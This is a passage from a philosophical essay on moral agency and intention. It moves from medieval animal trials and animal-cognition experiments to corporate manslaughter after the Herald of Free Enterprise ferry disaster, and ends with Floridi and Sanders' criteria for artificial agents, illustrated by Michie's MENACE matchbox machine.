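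Historians have explained the trials in several other ways. Many early writers, including Evans, attributed them to superstition. Evans adds that people feared demons would take possession of a place if a killing there went unpunished. Girgen objects that recorded trials were most frequent between the late fifteenth and late seventeenth centuries, when European criminal law was becoming more systematic. A more practical explanation is that the trials removed pigs that might kill again, but killing the pigs without a trial would have done this at less expense. The French jurist Laurent Bouchel wrote in 1615 that hanging a pig warned parents and nurses not to leave infants alone. The judges at Senlis did threaten to fine people who let their pigs roam, although earlier courts had usually treated the owner as blameless.

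The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggests that a trial made a senseless death seem part of a lawful world. J. J. Finkelstein thought the animal's real offence was to overturn the order in which God had placed humans above beasts. Girgen favours the explanation that people wanted both to restore order and to take revenge, but warns that motives probably varied from place to place.

Most of these explanations do not require anyone to have believed that the pig meant to kill. Finkelstein wrote that an ox that gores a person has rebelled against the hierarchy whether it acted viciously or moved involuntarily. Revenge comes closer to requiring this belief, and the sow's punishment at Falaise did copy the child's wounds, but a person can also take revenge on an animal merely because it caused the loss.

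Some of the famous trials may never have happened. In 1266 a pig was burned at Fontenay-aux-Roses for eating a child. Girgen, like many other writers, treats this as the oldest recorded prosecution of an animal by a secular court in Western Europe. Frank, in *The Pig That Was Not Convicted of Homicide*, went back to the two surviving accounts and found no charge, hearing or sentence in either. The "cour" they mention was probably a courtyard, not a law court, and the man in charge was the abbey's steward. Frank thinks the villagers most likely burned the pig because they considered it impure after it had eaten human flesh. A receipt does show that the authorities at Falaise paid an executioner, but we can't learn from it what they thought was going on in the sow's mind.

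### Davidson on thought without language

What a sow's judges believed does not settle whether she can intend anything. Davidson argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982) that creatures without language have no beliefs, and therefore no wants or intentions.

Davidson took an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. It seems natural to say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, we can ask whether the dog believes the cat went up the oldest tree. Davidson thought the dog's behaviour could not settle such questions, because a belief about a tree gets its content from many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water.

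Davidson's main argument has three steps. First, every want or intention depends on having beliefs. Second, a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which means grasping that what it believes might be false. A man who thinks there is a coin in his pocket and finds none is surprised, and part of being surprised is recognizing that he was wrong. Third, a creature gets the idea of being wrong about a shared world only by communicating with others through language. Davidson admitted that he could not prove this last step. He also accepted that people have no better way to explain what dogs do than to talk about their beliefs, but he pointed out that someone might also have no better way to explain what a heat-seeking missile does.

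If Davidson is right, no animal acts intentionally, and neither does a baby before it learns to talk. The criterion would then exclude them all before we even considered morality. But the second step of his argument seems too demanding. A dog that finds no cat in the oak and tries the maple has corrected a mistake, and it needed only thoughts about cats and trees.

Recent evidence also casts doubt on the third step. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Hanna Schleihauf, Emily Sanford and colleagues offered chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary two boxes, one of which held food. A chimpanzee received a clue pointing to one box and chose, then received a clue pointing to the other and could choose again. Seeing food through a window was a strong clue, and hearing something rattle was a weak one. The chimpanzees tended to keep their first choice when the new clue was weaker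 and to switch when it was stronger. In a further test, the experimenters revealed that an earlier clue had been misleading, for instance because a stone had made the rattle, and the chimpanzees took this into account. An animal that simply followed the most vivid cue could produce the first result, but the second is harder to explain that way. The chimpanzees seem to have some grasp of the difference between good and bad evidence, even though they have no language.

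### Korsgaard on assessing one's own grounds

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the Kantian tradition, accepts that animals act for purposes. In *Morality and the Distinctiveness of Human Action* (2006), she argues that humans differ because they can evaluate an impulse before acting on it. A frightened deer sees something to run from and runs, while a frightened person can also notice that fear is inclining him to run and ask whether it gives him a good reason. Someone who can ask this needs an answer before he acts, so he has to govern himself by some principle about what counts as a reason. Korsgaard calls this capacity normative self-government. She holds that morality applies only to beings that have it, so a male lion that kills his predecessor's cubs acts for a purpose but does nothing wrong.

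On this view, most animals act intentionally but are not moral agents. Korsgaard's requirement resembles Aristotle's distinction between voluntary action and choice, but it is stricter because the agent must be able to question the end that Aristotle's deliberator takes for granted.

The chimpanzee experiments suggest that chimpanzees have part of what Korsgaard calls reason, which is the power to assess the grounds of both beliefs and actions. The chimpanzees seem to have assessed grounds for a belief about where the food was, but nothing in the experiments suggests that they asked whether wanting the food was a good enough reason to take it.

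### Bekoff and Pierce on the morality of social species

The ethologist Marc Bekoff and the philosopher Jessica Pierce do not think morality requires this kind of reflection. In *Wild Justice* (2009), they define it as a set of behaviours that concern others and regulate life in a social group, and sort these into cooperation, empathy and justice. Much of their evidence comes from play. Dogs, wolves and coyotes bow to invite one another to play, and then bite more gently than they could. A stronger animal may roll over and let a weaker one win. An animal that bites too hard often bows again before play resumes, and one that bows and then attacks in earnest tends to lose its playmates. Among coyotes that Bekoff studied in the wild, about 60 per cent of yearlings that drifted away from their group died, compared with about 20 per cent of those that stayed. He suggests that unfair players are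 more likely to drift away, but the death rates alone do not show this.

Bekoff and Pierce think each species has its own morality, so a wolf does no wrong to an elk. By the same reasoning, the sow of Falaise could at most have violated the standards of pigs, and a human court had no grounds to try her.

Korsgaard could accept all these observations and still deny that they concern morality, because she uses the word differently from Bekoff and Pierce. Bekoff and Pierce define moral behaviour by what it does for the group. A coyote might bite gently because it cares about its partner, or only because hard biting ends the game, and their definition does not distinguish between these motives.

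### Rowlands's moral subject

In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Rowlands adds a category between moral patients and moral agents, which he calls moral subjects. A moral subject is at least sometimes motivated to act by moral reasons, but it need not be responsible for what it does. Rowlands discusses Eleanor, an elephant in Kenya who collapsed in 2003. Grace, a female from another family, used her tusks to lift Eleanor back onto her feet, and kept trying after Eleanor fell again. Perhaps Eleanor's distress moved Grace to help, even though Grace could not have put a principle of helping into words.

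The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. A being acts for a moral reason if it responds to something that makes the situation good or bad, such as another's suffering, and acts because of it.
2. An emotion can provide this response. Distress at another's suffering is fitting only if the suffering is bad, whether or not the one who feels it can think the thought "this is bad".
3. Some animals have such emotions and act on them.
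4. Critics reply that a motive has moral force only if the agent controls it, and that control requires the ability to step back and assess the motive.
5. But assessment cannot supply that control. A person's verdict on a motive depends on other attitudes, which may push him about just as the motive did. If he had to assess those too, he would never finish.
6. The lack of this ability therefore does not prevent animals from acting for moral reasons. It does prevent them from being responsible, because responsibility requires understanding what one is doing and being able to evaluate it.

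The fifth step shows that reflection cannot give anyone complete control over their motives, but Rowlands needs a stronger conclusion. Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control is not meant to be complete, and reflection may widen the range of reasons a person can respond to. Korsgaard can therefore keep a modest version of the fourth step.

Ordinary human kindness gives Rowlands a better reply. A man who sees a toddler stumble towards a pond and grabs her has not assessed his motives, but he has surely acted for a moral reason. Korsgaard would answer that he could have assessed them, and that this ability makes his act different from Grace's. But an ability he did not use does not seem to change what moved him. It seems much more relevant to whether we may blame him if he walks past, and Rowlands also connects it to blame.

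Rowlands's animal is moved by suffering but has no concept of wrongness, which makes it nearly the reverse of the psychopath who may know which acts are wrong but is unmoved by that knowledge. This possibility depends on the third step, a factual claim that a skilled observer could get wrong. Rowlands needs the animal's emotion to be about the other's distress. A baby that cries when it hears another baby cry may only be upset by the noise, and one can't tell from a single elephant's behaviour what its emotion is about.

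### Rats that free their companions

Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason tried to test this in *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011). They housed rats in pairs for two weeks, then shut one of each pair in a narrow clear tube inside an arena where the other could move about. The free rat could open the tube from outside by tipping its door, but nobody trained it to do so. The sessions lasted an hour a day for 12 days, and rats that learned to open the door typically took about a week. Of 30 rats with a trapped cagemate, 23 came to open the door regularly. Only five of 40 did so in the comparison conditions, which included an empty tube and a tube containing a toy rat.

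The experimenters then changed the arena so that the trapped rat came out into a separate enclosure, and the free rats kept opening the door. In another test they added a second tube containing five chocolate chips. The free rats opened both tubes and left an average of one and a half chips for their companion, although they could have eaten all five first.

Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2014) thought the rats might simply want company. In *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats*, they noted that Bartal's rats had first learned to open the door when this brought them a companion, so they may have carried on out of habit when it no longer did. Silberberg's team started some rats in the arrangement that ruled out contact. These rats showed little sign of learning to free the trapped rat, but they opened the door readily once doing so brought the two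 together.

This is a good objection to the 2011 experiment, but later work suggests that wanting company is not the whole explanation. Nobuya Sato and colleagues (2015), in *Rats demonstrate helping behavior toward a soaked conspecific*, put one rat in a pool of water, which rats dislike. Its cagemate learned to open a door to let the wet rat out, but rarely opened the door when the other rat was dry. In *Rats display empathic behavior independent of the opportunity for social interaction* (2020), Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel found that rats would release a partner from water even when the two could not meet afterwards. So at least some rats respond to another rat's predicament.

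A rat might still open the door to relieve its own distress. Bartal and colleagues (2016) gave rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, before the tube test. The drugged rats still opened a tube to get chocolate but mostly failed to free a companion. This result fits Rowlands's account if undrugged rats are distressed about the companion, but it fits equally well if they want an unpleasant feeling to stop.

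Wenjian Sun and colleagues reported in *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (2025) that mice placed with an anaesthetised partner first sniff and groom it, then bite its mouth and pull its tongue. These actions helped to open the partner's airway, and it recovered sooner. The mice stopped when it began to move, and did more for partners they knew. The objection about company is weaker here, because an unconscious mouse can offer little company. But the sequence varied little between mice, and evolution could have produced a routine that revives others without any mouse aiming to revive them. For Rowlands, the mouse would have to be moved by its partner's plight, and the partner's faster recovery does not show that it was.

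### Thieves that other chimpanzees leave alone

Helping bears on whether animals act for moral reasons, but being answerable also requires someone to call the wrongdoer to account. In *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees* (2012), Katrin Riedl, Keith Jensen and colleagues tested captive chimpanzees in groups of three. One animal could steal food from another by pulling it out of the victim's reach. A third, watching from its own cage, could then work a device that stopped the thief from eating the food. In other trials, the thief stole from the animal that controlled the device. Dominant chimpanzees often retaliated when their own food was stolen, but they did not punish thefts from others, even from their relatives. By contrast, Katherine McAuliffe, Jillian Jordan and Felix Warneken found in *Costly third-party punishment in young children* (2015) that six-year-olds would give up sweets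 to stop a child they had never met from sharing unfairly with another.

The result does not show that chimpanzees are indifferent to how others behave. *Impartial third-party interventions in captive chimpanzees* (Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues, 2012) describes high-ranking chimpanzees breaking up fights without taking sides. People also ignore many thefts that they know are wrong. But we would expect an animal that merely resents losing its own food to retaliate, and the experiment found nothing beyond that kind of retaliation.

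Dorna Behdadi argues in *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency* (2021) that philosophers should look for moral agency more in how animals treat one another than in what each can do alone. Her best example is dogs at play. When one bites too hard, the other stops, and the game resumes only once the biter changes its behaviour. This holds the biter to a standard, and it comes closer to the social reading of "within a society" than anything in the Riedl experiment. But the dog that stops does not ask why the other bit so hard, and the biter cannot defend itself or dispute the standard. The biter can also learn that hard biting ends games without understanding that it hurt the other dog.

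Acting intentionally, acting for a moral reason and being answerable usually go together in human adults, so it is easy to treat them as one thing. The sow at Falaise very likely acted intentionally in the everyday sense, since she wanted to eat and bit what was in front of her. As far as anyone knows, she did not see the child's pain as a reason to stop, and she certainly could not have understood why she was being hanged. A rat that frees its cagemate may, unlike the sow, be concerned for another, but punishing a rat for leaving its cagemate in the tube would make no more sense than hanging the sow did.

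## Companies: whether an organisation can intend and be blamed

Unlike the sow at Falaise, a company can receive a complaint, give reasons for what it did and change its rules. But it has no body or brain apart from those of the people who work for it. When a newspaper reports that a company decided something, the company may have formed an intention of its own, or the phrase may just be shorthand for its managers. English judges had to take a position on this after a ferry disaster in 1987.

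### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the vehicle deck as the ship gathered speed, and it rolled over a few minutes after leaving the harbour. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, lists 193 deaths, although the official investigation had confirmed 188 when it reported.

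The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun saw that they were open but did not think closing them was part of his work. The chief officer was supposed to make sure someone closed them, but he left when he thought he saw the assistant bosun coming. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and had no light there to show whether they were open. Under the company's standing orders, he was to assume the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem, and nobody did.

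Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, blamed the captain, the chief officer and the assistant bosun, but found that the underlying faults lay higher up in the company. He concluded that it was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Another of its ferries had sailed with open doors in 1983, after the crewman responsible fell asleep. Captains had asked for warning lights on the bridge, but managers ashore treated the request as a joke, and one asked whether the captains needed a light to tell them if the man on the doors was "awake and sober". The company fitted lights to its other ships within days of the disaster.

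According to a minister's written answer in Hansard (1990), the government followed up the inquiry's recommendations with the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 and eight sets of regulations. Many of the bereaved families also wanted a conviction. In 1989 prosecutors charged seven people, from the assistant bosun up to senior managers, and the company, which had by then become P&O European Ferries (Dover), with manslaughter.

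Mr Justice Turner accepted that a company could in principle commit manslaughter. But under the identification doctrine, which English courts then applied, the prosecution had to show that someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" was personally guilty. The court would then treat that person's guilt as the company's. The prosecution could not combine several managers' carelessness to establish the company's guilt. In October 1990 Turner directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior people on trial, because the evidence did not show that any of them had recklessly ignored an obvious and serious risk. The prosecution then dropped its case against the other two.

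The doctrine favoured large companies, whose directors are usually far from the dangerous work. In 1994, OLL Ltd, a small business that ran an activity centre, became the first company convicted of manslaughter by an English court, after four teenagers drowned on one of its canoe trips. The jury also convicted its managing director.

Parliament created a new offence in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which came into force in April 2008. An organisation commits it if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care to the person who died. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation. The part senior managers played must be a substantial element of the breach, but prosecutors no longer have to find one manager who is personally guilty. Jurors may also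 consider whether attitudes and accepted practices in the organisation encouraged or tolerated the failure, which is very close to what Sheen had described.

The new offence does not require intention, so a jury can convict a company without believing that it has a mind. Parliament had practical reasons for wanting such convictions, much as it has for setting the minimum age of criminal responsibility at ten. The 2007 Act is therefore weak evidence that companies are moral agents.

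### French's internal decision structure

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that companies have intentions. He started from Davidson's point that one event can have several true descriptions and be intentional under only some of them. Suppose a director raises her hand at a board meeting about buying a rival. She is also casting a vote, and if hers is the deciding vote in favour, the company is buying the rival. French thought the last description could be as true as the others, and that the purchase could be something the company itself intended.

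French argued that this is true because of the company's internal decision structure. The structure consists of an organisation chart, which sets out who holds which position and who answers to whom, and rules that determine when those people's acts count as the company's decisions. Many of the rules come from company policy. As Willem Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, French held that this structure subordinates the intentions and acts of individuals and combines them into a corporate decision.

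The directors' private reasons then no longer matter. One may vote for the purchase to please the chairman, and another may have taken a bribe. If the board follows its procedure and the purchase fits a policy of opening new routes, the company buys its rival to open new routes, even if no director voted for that reason.

On French's account, the company intended the Herald to sail on time but did not intend it to sail with open doors, which no policy called for. The standing orders told captains to treat silence as a sign that the ship was ready, so the absence of a message counted as an official judgement that it could sail. Ruth did not intend her neighbour's guest to die either, but she could not have known about the guest, whereas the company had plenty of warning about the doors.

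French concluded that companies can be full members of the moral community. He treated having intentions as enough for moral responsibility, but the case of *RP* shows why that step needs more support. His account also leaves it unclear whose intentions these are. Directors write a company's policies, so the company's aims might simply be the directors' own.

### The discursive dilemma

Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) answers this doubt by describing a group whose judgement cannot be that of any member. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can each bear the loss of pay. They vote as follows.

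| Question | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the protection work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can each of us bear the loss of pay? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we give up the rise? | No | No | No | No |

Each employee is consistent. A thinks that the protection would not work, B that the danger is not serious, and C that the loss would be too great, so each has a good reason to vote against the sacrifice. But only one employee rejects each condition, so each condition has majority support. If the group adopts the majority view on every question, it accepts all three conditions but rejects the sacrifice it agreed should follow from them.

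Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts. Three judges might have to decide whether a defendant's negligence caused an injury and whether he owed the victim a duty of care. A majority can answer yes to each question while only one judge answers yes to both and finds him liable. With only two premises, at least one judge must accept both, because a premise that wins a majority of three has at most one opponent. All three judges can have a reason to reject the conclusion only if there are at least three premises.

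If the employees let all four majority votes stand, the group contradicts itself. To be consistent, it must overrule at least one of them. If it follows the votes on the premises, it makes a sacrifice that every member opposes. If it keeps its refusal, it must reject one of the premises, for instance by holding that the danger is not serious when two of its three members think it is. Either way, the group holds a judgement that most or all of its members do not share.

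They could avoid the problem by acting only on unanimous votes, but that would leave many questions unsettled. Taking the questions one at a time would not help either. Suppose they vote in January that the danger is serious, in March that the protection would work and in May that the loss is bearable. Together, these votes commit them to a sacrifice that none of them wants. Pettit expects any group that makes judgements over a long period to face cases like this eventually.

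A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem either. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Pettit considered procedures that accept any combination of consistent individual opinions, give every member equal weight, and settle every question by the same method, based only on the members' opinions on that question. They proved that when the questions are logically connected, as they are here, no such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements. A group that insists on consistency must sometimes let its answer to one question depend on what its members think about others.

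This argument is stronger than French's, because none of the employees holds the judgement in favour of the sacrifice. But it does not show that the group has a mind. A spreadsheet could count the votes on the premises and print "make the sacrifice", and nobody would say that the spreadsheet believed it. The employees also have more control than the example suggests. If A can predict the votes on the premises, A can lie and vote that the danger is not serious. That premise then loses by two votes to one, and there is no sacrifice.

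The judgement is more plausibly the group's own if the group goes on to act on it. For example, the employees might spend the money, defend the decision with the reasons the group adopted, and treat it as settled when the next question comes up. If they ignore the judgement the following week, there is little reason to say that the group ever believed it.

### Three conditions for holding a group responsible

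A group that forms judgements and acts on them may still not be open to blame. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit say that a group agent, an organisation with judgements and goals of its own, is fit to be held responsible when it meets three conditions:

1. It faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something right or wrong.
2. It can understand the options and has the evidence it needs to judge them morally.
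3. It has the control required to choose between them.

Meeting these conditions takes more than acting intentionally. List (2021) says in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that animals may be intentional agents but cannot bear responsibility, because they cannot make judgements about right and wrong. His later version of the conditions also requires the agent to respond appropriately to those judgements, and the two abilities together amount to normative competence.

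The ferry company clearly faced a morally significant choice when its captains asked for warning lights, because passengers' lives depended on the answer. It is more doubtful whether the company could judge that choice. Sheen found that the directors did not appreciate their responsibility for the safe management of their ships. But treating the company as too badly organised to make moral judgements about safety, and so no more to blame than JoJo, would give companies a better excuse the worse their arrangements were. Glanville Williams disliked a similar result in the law on children.

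List and Pettit reply that holding organisations responsible can lead them to develop the abilities that responsibility requires, much as parents help children become responsible by treating them as a little more responsible than they are. List adds that regulators should license powerful organisations for high-stakes work only if those organisations have procedures for making moral judgements and acting on them. These are good reasons for a policy, but they do not show that this company had the required abilities in 1987. The captains' letters are better evidence, because managers read them, understood what the captains were asking for and replied. The company had the means to judge the risk but failed to use them, and Aristotle would not have excused that kind of ignorance.

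Control is a puzzling condition for a company, since a company can act only through people, and here the assistant bosun was asleep. List and Pettit compare the situation to a closed flask of boiling water. The flask cracks when one molecule strikes a weak point in the glass, but because the water is boiling, some molecule was almost bound to do so. The assistant bosun was like that molecule. With no lights and no requirement to report that the doors were closed, someone was likely to fail to close them one day without anybody noticing. The company could have changed this, and fitting the lights took only days once it decided to.

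Pettit argues in *Responsibility Incorporated* that blaming the company is not redundant even if some of the crew and managers were also at fault, because individuals may have excuses that the company lacks. The captain could say he had relied on a rule he did not write, and a manager could say that safety at sea was another department's concern. The company had written the rule and contained all the departments, so it had neither excuse.

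### Velasquez's objection that only members act

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez rejects this whole approach. In *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983), he argues that people are responsible only for acts that originate in them, meaning acts they intend and carry out by moving their own bodies. A company has no body to move, and although its policies may shape what its members intend, the acts always begin with the members. Fourie considers this the strongest sustained objection to treating organisations as agents.

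List replies that members' actions can contribute to a company's act, and even form part of it, without that act being theirs. If a clerk processes a payment with no idea that it is a bribe, the company bribes an official partly through her action, but she does not bribe anyone. List holds that members share responsibility for a company's act only if they had a relevant role in it, by knowingly carrying it out, by authorising it or by designing the organisation that produced it.

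Velasquez could answer that somebody else in the company must have known about the bribe, and that this person is the briber. That is often true of bribes, but the Herald is a harder case for him because nobody decided that she should sail with open doors. He would have to say that her sailing resulted from many smaller faults by individuals and that there was no further wrong. Some people will accept that, but it misses Sheen's finding that the company kept a dangerous system in place despite several chances to change it.

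Velasquez developed a second objection in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003). He argued that beliefs and intentions literally exist in the conscious minds of individual people, but we speak of a company's beliefs and intentions only as if it had them. We do so either because its behaviour resembles a person's or because a group such as a legislature has declared that everyone should treat it as having them. A company's policies and minutes are about ferries only because people read them that way, much like the word "butter" on the shopper's list and unlike his thought of butter.

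List thinks the resemblance is evidence of real agency. Economists explain what firms do, and scholars of international relations explain what countries do, by treating them as agents with goals and beliefs. If scientists cannot explain an entity's behaviour without describing it in this way, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think the description is true. He defines an intentional agent as an entity that has states representing how things are and how it would like them to be, and that can act on both, whether or not it is conscious.

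This reply will not persuade anyone who thinks only conscious minds have intentions, and it has a weakness even if they are wrong. Davidson pointed out that someone's best explanation of a heat-seeking missile's behaviour might be that it has wants and beliefs. List accepts that being explicable in this way is only evidence of agency, so he needs to identify the states that explain the behaviour. For a well-run company, he can point to its accounts, plans and official decisions, together with the people who update and act on them. This seems a reasonable case that companies have intentions in his sense. It does not give companies intrinsic aboutness, so a standard account that requires the kind of mental states people have would still exclude them.

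Velasquez also worries that blaming companies may let guilty managers escape attention, and that a fine may fall on shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong. These are serious objections to careless punishment, but they don't show that the company is not to blame, just as a parent can be to blame even though a fine would leave less money for the children.

### Whether a company has to feel guilt

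Amy Sepinwall accepts for the sake of argument that a company might have beliefs and intentions, but denies that this would make it an appropriate target for blame. She argues in *Blame, Emotion, and the Corporation* (2017) that blame is meant to make wrongdoers feel the wrong they have done, and a company cannot feel anything. Its managers may feel guilty about what it did, but their guilt is not the company's, and a company may apologise only because its lawyers advised it to.

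Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess defend companies against this kind of objection in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017). They accept that full moral agency may require attitudes such as guilt and indignation, and that a company must have these attitudes itself, not just through its members. But they identify guilt by what it does. A guilty person recognises that she has done wrong, keeps returning to it, wants to make amends and becomes less likely to do it again. They argue that a company can have states that work this way. It might acknowledge a wrong in its official decisions, compensate the victims at a real cost to itself and reorganise to prevent a repeat. If we already accept that companies can have beliefs without inner experience, they see no good reason to require it for guilt.

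The ferry company's warning lights show how hard it would be to apply this account. A guilty company would fit them within days, but so would one that feared lawsuits and empty ships. The experiments on rats raised the same doubt about motives. With a company, an investigator can at least read the minutes to see what moved the board, or check whether the company went on making amends after the publicity ended.

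Sepinwall can still say that such a pattern leaves out the painful part of guilt, and that blame is worthwhile because of that pain. But her requirement would also exempt psychopaths, who feel little or no guilt, even when they are intelligent adults who knowingly hurt others for gain. Talbert would certainly reject that, and criminal courts do too. Those who agree with Wolf would find it easier to accept, but Wolf's own test is the ability to correct one's values, which a company may have without feeling anything.

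### List's comparison with AI

List argues that companies and AI systems raise the same questions because both can meet his definition of an intentional agent without being individual human beings. He suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people rather than electronics. He thinks that establishing that a company or AI system is an intentional agent does not settle whether it can also judge right and wrong.

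Both can also cause harm for which individual people do not seem to bear enough blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot predict what the machines will do. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses the makers, but he thinks such gaps are possible and treats the Herald as an earlier example. He does not infer from a gap that something must be responsible, since an entity still has to meet the conditions. A hurricane, for example, is not blameworthy even when it does enormous damage for which hardly anyone is to blame.

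List would therefore allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes on full responsibility for it. In a published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that the first option requires too much of engineers when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability can fill the gap only if holding the group responsible is already independently justified. If that is right, the second option relies on the theory of corporate responsibility and cannot support it.

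List discusses two places where the comparison is weaker. First, a company is made up of people, whereas people only build an AI system and start it. The theorem about voting shows how a group's judgements can differ from those of its members even though the members' judgements determine them. There is no matching theorem for AI. List replies that none is needed, since nobody thinks a designer's opinions determine what an autonomous system does the way votes determine a group's decision. He points out that parents shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The analogy is fair about causation. But a grown child is responsible because she has become able to judge and answer for herself, and whether an AI system has become able to do this is the point in dispute.

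The second weakness is more serious. List uses Pettit's term "conversable" for an entity that can respond when others challenge its actions with moral reasons. Companies are conversable, but perhaps only because their employees are. When the captains wrote to ask for lights, the people who opened the letters already knew what drowning was and why it mattered. The company needed only a procedure for passing their judgement to someone who could act on it. An AI system has no such people inside it. List answers that conversability, like agency, can be produced in different ways, and that an artificial system would need some other mechanism, though in 2021 he did not claim that any existing system had one.

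This answer shows that artificial moral agents are possible in principle, but companies are poor evidence that anyone could build one, because every company that has responded to a moral reason has relied on people who could already understand it. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019) compare robots with collectives to argue the opposite, that neither are morally responsible.

The line between the two cases is also becoming less clear as organisations hand some of their decisions to software. At the University of Oxford's conference *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), David Storrs-Fox gave a talk on whether a group agent made up of humans and AI could be blameworthy. Whether a group made up only of AI agents could be blameworthy is a further question. In a mixed organisation, much may depend on who or what reads the warnings it receives. If a program had answered the captains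 in 1985 and no manager had read their letters, the company could have understood the danger only through the program, if the program could understand it at all.

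## Simple computer programs: Floridi and Sanders against Johnson

A program that answered the ferry captains' letters could have caused deaths without understanding a word of them. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) offer a criterion for moral agency that such a program might still meet. They argue that an entity can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, a view they call "mind-less morality". Their criterion therefore doesn't require intentional action, and quite simple programs can meet it. Johnson replied two years later that no computer can be a moral agent by itself, because none can form an intention to act. The two sides hardly disagree about what programs do, so their dispute shows fairly clearly what difference it makes to require intention.

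### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders start from a conversation in which three people describe the same thing, probably a car, by different features. Anne, a collector who might buy it, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who likes to tinker, says the engine is not the original and the leather is worn. Carole, an economist, says it holds its value but spare parts are expensive.

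An observable, such as the number of previous owners, is a variable with a definite range of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the thing the variable represents. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Anne's level leaves out the engine, and Ben's leaves out the owners. A buyer who considers everything either of them mentions uses a more detailed level than both.

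Floridi and Sanders hold that nobody can sensibly say whether something is an agent without first choosing a level of abstraction. They deny that this makes all answers equally good, because people can compare levels by how well each serves a purpose, for instance by how much it explains.

They then treat anything that changes as a transition system, which is a set of states and the transitions between them. A transition is external if it involves input from the surroundings or output to them, and internal otherwise. Whether a transition counts as external or internal also depends on the level of abstraction. To an observer who can see a car's speed but not its accelerator, the car seems to speed up by itself.

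At a given level, a system is an agent if it passes three tests:

1. Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
2. Autonomy: the system can change its state without directly responding to an interaction.
3. Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

A hospital thermostat that controls a heater according to the room temperature and the patients' condition is interactive, but not autonomous or adaptable. A future thermostat that could also change state by itself and revise its own criteria would be an agent. Autonomy here is much weaker than Kant's idea of freedom, since it requires only that the observer cannot trace some of the system's changes to an input.

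### A machine made of matchboxes

In 1961 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, described a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. He built it from matchboxes and beads and called it MENACE, short for Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face on its turn. Each bead's colour stands for a square. A human operator finds the box that matches the board, draws a bead from it at random and plays in the square the bead stands for.

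After each game, the operator changes the contents of every box he used, and after enough games MENACE stops losing. If MENACE lost, he leaves out the bead he picked from each box. If it drew, he puts the bead back with one more of the same colour, and if it won, he adds three more. For example, if a box holds three red, three blue and three green beads, the chance of picking red is one in three. If the operator picks red and MENACE loses, two of the remaining eight beads are red, and the chance falls to one in four. If MENACE wins, six of the 12 beads are red, and the chance rises to one in two.

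MENACE counts as an agent for a spectator who can see the board and the results of many games, but not the boxes. It responds to its opponent's moves, so it is interactive. It sometimes plays differently from the same position, so it seems autonomous. It also plays better over time. It used to choose a certain square a third of the time and now chooses it half the time, so the rule by which it plays seems to have changed.

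The operator can see the boxes as well. He knows that the rule has always been to draw a bead at random from the matching box and add or remove beads afterwards. Only the machine's state, which includes the number of beads in each box, has changed. For the operator, MENACE is therefore not adaptable, and so not an agent.

| What the observer can see | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
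|---|---|---|---|---|
| One game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Many games and their results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many games, the boxes and the instructions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Floridi and Sanders accept this result. They think the spectator's level is the natural one for most commercial software, because its users cannot inspect the code. But then a company could decide whether its program is an agent for its customers by keeping the code secret or publishing it. Ruth's moral agency surely does not depend on whether a neurologist has scanned her brain. If scientists could describe her brain completely as states that change by fixed laws, her learning would look like beads going in and out of boxes, and she would fail the test of adaptability too.

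Floridi and Sanders can reply that the level should suit the purpose. The operator's level explains MENACE well because anyone can count beads. When a program contains millions of adjustable numbers, reading them may reveal little about what it will do, and the spectator's level may explain more. This is reasonable, but their method does not settle which level suits the purpose of holding an entity to account.

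### Morality as a threshold

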